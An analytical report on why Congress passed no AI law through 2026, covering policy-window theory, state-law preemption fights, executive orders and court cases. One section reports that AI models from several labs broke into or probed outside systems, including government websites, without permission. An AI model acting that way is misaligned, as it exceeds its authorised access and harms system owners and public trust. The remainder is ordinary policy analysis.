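Congress does not appear to have passed a standalone AI law in 2026. In August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted bill on Steptoe's tracker. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), dated November 27, described many proposals for frontier AI but no law. A very narrow bill could have passed unnoticed. The AI Training Act, which Software Improvement Group lists, attracted little attention when Congress enacted it in 2022 to set up AI training for federal purchasing staff.

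Congress could still pass large bills in other areas, so a general breakdown of Congress can't fully explain the lack of AI laws. For example, a bipartisan housing bill became law in July 2026 even though Trump refused to sign it (ABC News, *Senators celebrate bipartisan housing bill becoming law despite Trump's refusal to sign*, 2026).

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a theory of why a proposal can wait for years and then pass in weeks. Kingdon interviewed officials and others involved in federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that three things develop fairly independently: the problems people worry about, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political mood, including who holds office. A policy window opens when a problem or a political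 change gives advocates a chance to connect all three. Advocates still have to make that connection, and the window may close within months.

Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new Congress or the expiry of a program. Others follow disasters, which Thomas Birkland called focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time.

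Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects on policy differed, depending largely on whether an organized group was ready to use the event. Environmental groups were ready when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, and Congress, which had been arguing over oil spill liability for more than a decade, passed a law the next year.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply after a bill has passed or failed than before. We can say that a policy window was open if the bill passed, and that the window was closed or nobody used it in time if the bill failed. A fair test of the theory has to include shocks that produced no law as well as those that did.

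### The drug safety law of 1938

In the fall of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No federal law required safety testing. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

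Senator Royal Copeland had been trying to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906 since June 1933. Patent medicine makers and the newspapers that earned money from their advertisements fought the early versions. After the deaths, the Agriculture Department, which then housed the drug agency, recommended federal control of new drugs before sale. Congress added a requirement that companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938.

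This fits Kingdon and Birkland well, but the deaths probably explain the drug-testing requirement better than the law as a whole. The Senate had passed a version of Copeland's bill in March 1937, months before anyone took the elixir, so some food and drug law might have passed anyway. Even with a bill that far along, Congress took about eight months after the deaths to pass the law.

### Cambridge Analytica

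In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never used the quiz app that collected the data, but Facebook's rules at the time let it collect data about its users' friends. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for about ten hours that April, and senators introduced several privacy bills.

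Congress enacted none of them. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 under an earlier settlement, and California passed its own privacy law within months of the scandal. The most promising federal privacy bill came in 2022 and also failed, partly because of disagreement over how it would affect state laws.

The scandal was sudden and got enormous publicity, but few of the 87 million people could say how it had affected them. Congress also had no privacy bill that both parties and the main companies had already mostly accepted.

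On April 11, 2018, the day Zuckerberg appeared before a House committee, Trump signed a law that removed some of Section 230's protection from websites that facilitate sex trafficking. It had passed the House 388–25 and the Senate 97–2. The law was narrow, its supporters could point to particular victims, and Facebook had endorsed it. Public anger at technology companies was probably greater over Cambridge Analytica, which led to no federal law, so anger alone doesn't seem to be enough.

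### The AI security incidents of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. According to Lau and colleagues, the systems in OpenAI's case included US and Australian government websites. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about self-improving AI, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

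*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found a broader willingness among members of Congress to regulate AI. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

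Very little of this led to votes. Republican John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government. He thought it was the only AI bill with any chance of passing in the near term, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. The Senate blocked the request, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, on the Investment Watch Blog. Around the end of the month, a Republican also objected to an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner. The Senate did pass two uncontroversial Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

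Cruz and Klobuchar, who had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act together, were also negotiating a broader AI bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks had stalled by September 29, and that Cruz said any markup would have to wait until after the election. Two months later, Faisal blamed fights between committees, but members also disagreed about the substance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted Johnson saying that companies "can self-regulate", while Maria Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Trump was calling the danger a "hoax".

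The incidents had more effect outside Congress. OpenAI paused some training, California enacted a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and the White House got six companies to sign a voluntary accord on September 29. Kingdon observed that a policy window can close once people feel they have dealt with the problem, and the accord gives reluctant members of Congress a reason to feel that way.

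By Birkland's definition, the incidents are also fairly weak focusing events. They pointed to worse harm ahead, but they killed no one and had hardly any victims the public could name. People learned about them through a series of company announcements, sometimes well after the fact. Still, it's too early to say that they failed to produce a law. Only about four months had passed between the first disclosures and early December, with an election in the middle. Congress took twice as long in 1937 and 1938, when a bill was already well advanced.

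### What the successful bills shared

| Law or proposal | Victims the public could picture | Affected companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety law, 1938 | Yes | Divided | Enacted |
| Sex trafficking law, 2018 | Yes | Divided, with Facebook in favor | Enacted |
| Privacy bills after Cambridge Analytica | Few | Mostly against strict rules | Not enacted |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Yes | Several in favor | Enacted |
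| GENIUS Act, 2025 | No | Largely in favor | Enacted |

In all four enacted cases, lawmakers had bill text well before the final effort to pass it, the affected companies weren't united against it, and the president was willing to sign it. The three recent laws were also narrow compared with a general law on privacy or AI safety. Congressional leaders gave all four bills floor time, but every standalone bill needs floor time to pass, so we can infer little from this about why leaders gave it.

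Sympathetic victims helped some of these bills, but the GENIUS Act didn't need them, and the DEFIANCE Act and the Kids Online Safety Act have stalled despite them. A law can also pass long after a shock. The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, in a crash that destroyed about $40 billion, and Congress took three more years to pass stablecoin rules.

A few cases cannot prove which condition mattered. The conditions tend to occur together, because a narrow bill gets less opposition from companies and a president is happier to support a bill that few people oppose. These are also famous cases, and some forgotten bills probably met all the same conditions but never got a vote.

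## Preemption: the dispute over state law that has blocked AI bills

None of the four standalone laws faced united opposition from the companies it covered. A frontier AI bill probably needs to avoid such opposition too, and the most likely way to do that is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Many AI developers want one national rule instead of dozens of state ones. State officials and most AI safety groups want to keep existing state rules, or at least get something better in exchange. Congress has argued over this trade since 2022, first on privacy and then on AI, without reaching a deal.

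Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. If a statute doesn't address preemption, courts sometimes infer it, for example when a company couldn't obey both laws at once. A president acting alone can't preempt state law, and an agency can do so only if a statute gives it the authority.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

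A federal **floor** displaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in force. A **ceiling** displaces stronger ones too, so only the federal rule remains. A **moratorium** stops states from enforcing their laws for a set period, and Congress can pass one without writing a federal rule to replace those laws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. One provision requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The table shows how different federal laws would affect that deadline.

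| Federal law | Deadline for a developer in California |
|---|---|
| Floor of 30 days | 15 days |
| Floor of 7 days | 7 days |
| Ceiling of 30 days | 30 days |
| Ceiling of 7 days | 7 days |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | None |

A ceiling can strengthen existing rules. One set at 7 days would be stricter than California's rule and would cover the whole country. But it would loosen the 72-hour deadline that New York's RAISE Act sets from January 2027, and it would stop any state from setting a stricter rule later.

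Most safety rules are harder to compare than deadlines. If federal law required outside audits and a state instead gave employees the right to report dangers, a judge would probably have to decide whether the state's rule was "stronger". Bills therefore often include savings clauses, which list kinds of state law that would remain in force, and much of the bargaining is over those lists.

### Why state laws are worth something in a negotiation

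Companies can usually block a federal safety bill by helping one of its many opponents in Congress delay it. The bill's advocates have little to offer companies in return for dropping their opposition, because they can't match the industry's money and the companies are fairly comfortable when Congress does nothing. The exception is an end to state rules. Only Congress can provide that, and the rules become a bigger problem for companies the longer it does nothing.

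Suppose state AI laws impose a burden of 6 units on developers and give safety advocates a benefit of 5. Congress considers a federal law, with a ceiling on state rules, that would impose a burden of 4 and give a benefit of 7. Both sides would gain if the federal law replaced the state laws. If there were no state laws, the bill would raise developers' burden from 0 to 4, and they would fight it.

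Now suppose the states pass stricter laws, which cost developers 9 and are worth 8 to advocates. Developers would accept a much tougher federal law than before. But advocates would now reject the original bill, because it is worth 7 to them, less than the 8 they get from the state laws. State laws already in force therefore make a federal deal more attractive to the industry, but they also lead advocates to demand more from it.

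A moratorium would give developers relief from the state laws without their having to accept anything in return. They would then have little reason to support a federal safety law, at least until the moratorium ran out. This is a large part of why safety groups, including those that would accept preemption as part of a larger bargain, fought so hard against moratoriums in 2025.

### The 2022 privacy bill

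The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to such a bargain than any AI bill has. It would have restricted the personal data companies could collect, let people see and delete their data, and given them a limited right to sue. In exchange, it would have displaced most state privacy laws, with a long list of exceptions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022, with two California Democrats voting no.

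California had passed the country's first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and its voters had strengthened it by ballot measure in 2020. State officials objected that the federal bill would lock in one set of rules and stop California from improving its own. The bill's sponsors offered concessions, including a role for California's privacy agency in enforcing the federal law, but they weren't enough. In September 2022, Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said the bill didn't guarantee the protections that California's law did, and she never scheduled a vote.

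California Democrats held 42 of their party's roughly 220 House seats, so a Speaker from any state would have found it hard to ignore them. Besides preemption, the bill's enforcement provisions were also an obstacle. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought they were too weak and didn't take up the bill. It might well have died in her committee even if Pelosi had allowed a House vote.

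Supporters had a good argument that the bill was better than California's law in several respects, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supported it. EPIC has since fought every federal attempt to displace state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its positions differ mostly because the 2022 bill would have given people in 45 states privacy rights that their own states hadn't given them.

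That bargain has become harder to repeat because officials in more states have a privacy law to defend. Five states had passed broad privacy laws when the committee voted, and about twenty had by 2025.

### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into their main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that apply equally to AI and everything else, and it set no federal safety standard. A state requirement to report incidents, like California's, would have been unenforceable until 2035.

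The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said in early June that she hadn't known about the AI provision and would have voted no because of it. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though House leaders would presumably have dropped the provision rather than lose the bill.

Republicans chose a budget bill because they could pass it through reconciliation, which avoids the need for the 60 votes usually required to end debate in the Senate. It begins with a budget resolution, in which both chambers tell particular committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit by set amounts. Those committees write the bill. The Senate can debate it for only 20 hours, so no one can filibuster it. Senators then vote on amendments one after another, often through the night, and a simple majority passes the bill.

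The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what senators can put into a budget reconciliation bill. Any senator can object that a provision is "extraneous", meaning that it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, that its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other policy, or that it fails one of several other tests. The presiding officer rules on the objection, almost always following the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill goes forward, unless 60 senators vote to keep the provision.

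A plain ban on state AI laws would not change federal spending or revenue, so it would have failed the Senate's Byrd rule, which bars such provisions from budget reconciliation bills. The House has no Byrd rule, which is how the ban passed there.

### How the ban collapsed in the Senate

Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws if they accepted certain federal broadband funds. The parliamentarian allowed a version that Cruz's side described as applying only to a new $500 million, not to the broadband program's existing $42 billion.

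This made the provision much weaker, at least on paper. States could now keep their AI laws by refusing the money, and $500 million is only about $10 million per state, which California could easily have turned down. But senators disagreed about what the provision did as well as whether it was a good idea. Cantwell argued that the wording could still put a state's existing grant at risk, in which case refusing would have been much more expensive.

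Members of both parties opposed the ban. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that more than 260 state legislators called it "reckless" and that state attorneys general also opposed it. Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, quoted Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, as saying that the bill couldn't include "a provision that strips states of their right to regulate AI".

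Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican holdout. Tennessee, home to the country music industry, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of a performer's voice. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years. It also exempted laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and likeness, but only if they didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child safety groups and other opponents pointed out that a company could use that phrase to challenge almost any of the exempted laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision.

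Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike Cruz's provision. Cruz voted to strike it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote.

### What the 99–1 vote measured

The Senate was much more divided over whether states should regulate AI than that near-unanimous vote suggests. Striking the provision took a simple majority, and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, so four Republicans were enough. Once Blackburn had left the deal and Cruz didn't have the votes, his remaining supporters would have gained nothing by voting to keep the provision, and they would have gone on record against child safety groups and their own governors.

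Many of the 99 senators also had no objection to preemption in principle. Democrats could oppose a ban on state AI laws that offered nothing in return and still support a strong federal law that stopped states from setting stricter rules. Blackburn herself released a draft national AI law in March 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it generally reflected the White House's priorities, which include preempting state AI laws, although the two differed on copyright and developers' liability.

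The vote is good evidence that this moratorium was unpopular by the end, but we can infer very little from it about how many senators would vote for preemption with a real federal standard attached.

### The attempt to use the FY2026 defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the idea in November 2025, while negotiators were finishing the FY2026 NDAA. Trump endorsed it the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 sets of state rules. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill", Quinlan reported.

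Supporters hadn't published any text, so even sympathetic members couldn't tell which state laws would survive, and it was hard to offer opponents anything specific. Adams reports that by December 2, House Armed Services Committee Chairman Mike Rogers had said of the provision, "It doesn't have enough support." Rogers was helping to assemble the defense bill and had no obvious reason to endanger it for an AI measure.

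Scalise gave up the same day, saying the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the block on state AI laws. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, reported that Republicans including Greene and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis had pushed back. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in".

The moratorium failed in both the budget bill and the defense bill. The budget bill could pass through reconciliation without Democratic votes, but Cruz had to disguise the ban as a budget measure. The defense bill had no such limit on its contents, but it needed support from both parties and the agreement of a few negotiators. The main problem in both cases was that the ban offered its opponents nothing they wanted.

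### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that tried to pressure states over their AI laws without going through Congress. The order doesn't declare any state law void, which a president has no power to do.

The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state AI laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of the money left in the federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to preempt state laws under their existing powers, and told White House advisers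 to draft recommendations for Congress.

| Part of the order | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
| List of onerous state laws | March 11 | Not published by April 24 |
| Broadband funding conditions | March 11 | Not announced by April 24 |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | March 11 | Draft released for comment on July 1 |
| Communications commission proceeding | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
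| Recommendations to Congress | None | Published on March 20 |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported the three missed dates and noted that the assignments were hard because agencies had to devise new policies that would survive in court.

The broadband program involved in the funding threat had about $21 billion left in September, according to Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, far more than the $500 million in Cruz's version of the moratorium. But Congress created the program to expand internet access, and courts expect conditions on federal grants to bear some relation to a program's purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reported doubts about whether AI laws are related closely enough to that purpose, and about whether the condition would improperly coerce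 states.

On September 30, states were still waiting to learn how they could spend broadband money on anything besides construction, and six senators from both parties were pressing for an answer (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay frustrated states with strict AI laws and states with none.

The Federal Trade Commission's draft policy statement relies on implied preemption, describing a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported. A policy statement doesn't bind judges in any case; it only gives them and the states the commission's view of what the law already means.

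### What the White House asked Congress for

The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development at all. It would also stop states from penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning rules, and control over how their own agencies use AI.

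In return for preemption, the framework proposed federal child-safety requirements for age checks, parental controls and features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It offered very little on frontier safety. National security agencies would get enough technical staff to understand frontier models and would consult developers about the risks. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to make AI rules.

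Those recommendations would probably preempt California's 15-day reporting rule, because it applies specifically to frontier developers. No federal deadline would replace it. The proposal would therefore work much like a moratorium without an end date on frontier safety rules.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, welcomed the framework in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* and called a light-touch federal policy "essential". Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, described the framework as "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", according to Common Dreams.

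### What the courts decided in 2026

The most important case, in Colorado, ended without a ruling on the law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered businesses that use AI for decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called it the broadest state measure of its kind. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument does not involve preemption, so a win would not have shown that federal law displaces state AI rules.

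Three days later, a judge paused the case at the request of all parties, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. The legislature then replaced the law with a much narrower one, which passed 57–6 and 34–1, according to LawFuel. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

This looks like the order's biggest success, but the Trump administration was not solely responsible. Polis had expressed misgivings publicly when he signed the original law, and Colorado had already postponed it once before the order was issued. The National Law Review seems about right in attributing the push for a replacement "in part" to pressure from the administration.

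In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photos, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company there too. On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision leaves open whether the ban violates free speech, and xAI has appealed.

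A third xAI case concerns a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they used to train their models. A trial court refused to block that law as well. xAI appealed, and California asked the appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

None of these rulings establishes that existing federal law preempts a state AI law, and none concerns a frontier safety duty like the one in SB 53. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

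### The case for one national rule

A company that offers an AI model online offers it in every state at once. If states define terms like "high-risk" differently, the company has to check each definition and may follow the strictest one everywhere. California's legislature can then set policy for people in Ohio, who didn't elect it. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo creating the Justice Department task force, repeated Trump's argument that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups, which can't afford large legal departments.

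This argument is strong when applied to laws on how businesses use AI. Colorado's original act covered ordinary employers and lenders as well as AI companies, so many of the businesses that had to interpret it weren't AI specialists. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and even just tracking them costs a company money.

This argument is weaker against frontier safety laws. Few companies train frontier models, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, told Belanger that industry groups opposed to the act had estimated that a large company would need one additional employee to comply. Bores has an obvious interest in citing a low number, but even if the true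 number were many times higher, the cost would matter little to a company like Google.

Some state lawmakers accept the case for uniform rules. Bores agrees that a federal law would be better than a patchwork. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It also lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal law, so a well-written federal rule could remove much of the duplication without preempting state law.

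### The case against giving up state laws

Preemption would take effect when the president signed the bill, or soon after. The federal protections offered in exchange might need agency rules, staff and yearly funding, and any of these could fail to materialize. If the federal rule then turned out to be weak or out of date, states couldn't fix it, and Congress would need years to try. For example, Congress still hasn't enacted a successor to the 2022 privacy bill.

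The state laws at stake also cover much more than frontier AI. Adams reported that the attorneys general who opposed the 2025 moratorium listed state laws against explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material, spam calls and the use of algorithms to set rents. A broad ban could have voided protections that almost no one in Congress had said they wanted to remove.

Supporters of a ban reply that states could still punish people who use AI to cause harm. Bores answered that for some catastrophes, "we'll just sue the person afterwards" wouldn't satisfy anyone. His answer is a strong argument for having safety rules before a disaster, though not necessarily state rules.

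Advocates can overstate how much protection they would give up by accepting preemption. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a large developer. There is little public evidence yet that the law has changed how any company trains or tests a model. If the state laws turn out to do very little, advocates could gain by trading them for a modest federal duty to test models.

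Proposals for preemption have already become more favorable to the states. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Democrats' new majorities make it easier for them to hold out for better terms, but Trump could still veto the resulting bill.

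## Executive orders: how they are made and how they are undone

Nine days after House leaders gave up on putting a ban on state AI laws into the FY2026 NDAA, Trump signed an executive order against those laws. Presidents of both parties have turned to orders when Congress wouldn't act. An order needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it on their first day in office. The White House has changed party twice since the first major AI order in 2019, and some AI orders survived those changes much better than others.

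### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution doesn't mention executive orders. Presidents issue them under its grant of executive power, their duty to see that the laws are faithfully carried out, and their command of the military. These powers let a president direct executive branch employees. For most other purposes, the president needs power that Congress has already delegated by statute. The political scientist Sharece Thrower makes the same point in *Trump's executive orders can make change* and adds that courts can undo orders that exceed the president's authority.

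The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power. Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them.

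| What Congress has done | President's legal position | An AI or technology example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest | Requiring reports from companies under the Defense Production Act |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain | Requiring a license to release an AI model |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | Weakest | Suspending enforcement of the 2024 law on TikTok's ownership |

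Jackson put Truman's seizure in the weakest category, because Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 and decided against it.

Suppose a president ordered frontier developers to get a federal license before releasing a model. No statute authorizes or forbids this, so the order would start in the uncertain middle category. The steel case weighs against the order, because the Court wouldn't let a president take control of private businesses without a statute, even in wartime. If Congress then passed a law making model testing voluntary, the order would probably drop into the weakest category.

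A president who cites a statute can still lose in court, because judges decide what the statute covers. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency powers law didn't authorize Trump's tariffs.

A president who can't find a suitable statute can still influence companies by refusing to buy from those that won't accept the government's terms, but this power also has limits. In 2021, Biden relied on a 1949 purchasing law to order federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, and lower courts blocked the requirement in much of the country. To reach large employers without federal contracts, he had to go through the workplace safety agency, whose rule the Supreme Court blocked 6–3 in January 2022.

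### From draft to signature

White House staff or an agency usually writes the first draft of an order. The White House budget office circulates it to the agencies concerned, and Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal. None of this has to happen in public, and the president can skip most of it.

An executive order can change a lot late in the process, as Order 14409 did before Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government access to certain frontier models for up to 90 days before their developers shared them with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security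 Executive Order* (2026). So companies can bargain over an order much as they do over a bill, but they have far fewer people to persuade.

The closing provisions of an order also limit its force. Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes everything in it subject to available funding and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Most modern orders have similar language. If an agency ignores its instructions, the president can fire its head, but a member of the public usually can't sue to have the order carried out.

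### What revoking an order leaves in place

Revocation ends the president's instructions from that moment. It doesn't automatically cancel what agencies did while the instructions were in force.

A final agency rule normally stays in force until the agency completes the slower process of repealing it. Less formal policies can be hard to end too. In 2020, the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a program that protected immigrants who had arrived as children. The program rested on a 2012 department memo rather than a rule, but the Court held 5–4 that the administration hadn't properly considered the people who had come to depend on it.

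Signed contracts also continue until someone ends them, often at a cost. When Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, the government had to cancel contracts and change its position in land cases, and the finished sections stayed up. Published standards are in one sense more durable, because companies can keep following them after the government stops promoting them, although no one is required to follow a voluntary standard.

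### How long orders last

Between 1937 and January 2021, presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders and formally revoked only about a quarter of them.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017), the best-known study of why some orders last, covers revocations between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis to estimate the chance that a president will revoke a surviving order at a given time. The data supported Thrower's theory that this chance depends on both fixed features of the order and the politics of later years. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order when they disagreed more with the president who issued it. They were also more likely to revoke orders signed while one party held both the White House and Congress, perhaps because presidents who face a hostile Congress write more moderate orders.

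The main effects are weaker if we leave out a single order from 1986, in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described those orders as obsolete or inactive, so we can learn very little about political disagreement from their revocation.

Researchers later extended the data to January 2021 and examined the narrower question of whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. Orders that weren't merely ceremonial had an average 11 percent chance of being revoked in that term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order dated from a period of one-party control. Orders that directly disposed of something, for example by selling land, moving equipment or releasing secret records,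 were about 6.6 points less likely to be revoked. These made up most orders until the early 1950s but only about a fifth since the Reagan years.

An estimate based on that history would have been far too low in 2025. Biden signed 162 executive orders, so an 11 percent rate implies about 18 revocations over four years. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on January 20, 2025, in a single document. By comparison, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017.

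Biden's AI order was one of the 78. He signed it under divided government, which should have made it more likely to last, but it was revoked in under fifteen months. One order can't refute a statistical pattern, but anyone planning AI policy around executive orders should probably give more weight to the 2025 revocations than to the average since 1937. Researchers also know little about whether the way an administration drafts an order affects how long it lasts, a gap Thrower discusses in a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*.

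### What counting orders leaves out

A count of revocations can make orders look weaker than they are. In 2015, Obama ordered police departments to return some kinds of surplus military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles. The departments that had this equipment gave it up within six months. Trump revoked the order in 2017, so it appears in the data as a failure after two years, but the revocation had no practical effect on the equipment that police departments held.

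The count can also make orders look stronger than they are, because presidents often leave orders unrevoked after they stop having any effect. Even a new order from a sitting president may not be fully carried out. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*) and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). More than two months later, some agencies were still using the old term (Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), even though changing a word takes an agency almost no effort.

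The figures have two other limits that matter for AI. They leave out presidential memoranda, which can have the same legal effect as orders, and they count a complete reversal the same way as a revocation followed by a new order with much the same content.

### The AI orders from 2019 to 2026

| Document | President and date | Main content | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 | Trump, February 2019 | Research priorities and technical standards | Survived the change of party in 2021 |
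| Order 13960 | Trump, December 2020 | Principles for agencies' own use of AI | Survived the change of party in 2021 |
| Order 14110 | Biden, October 2023 | Safety, reporting and many other subjects | Revoked in January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | Biden, October 2024 | Military and intelligence use | Replaced in June 2026 |
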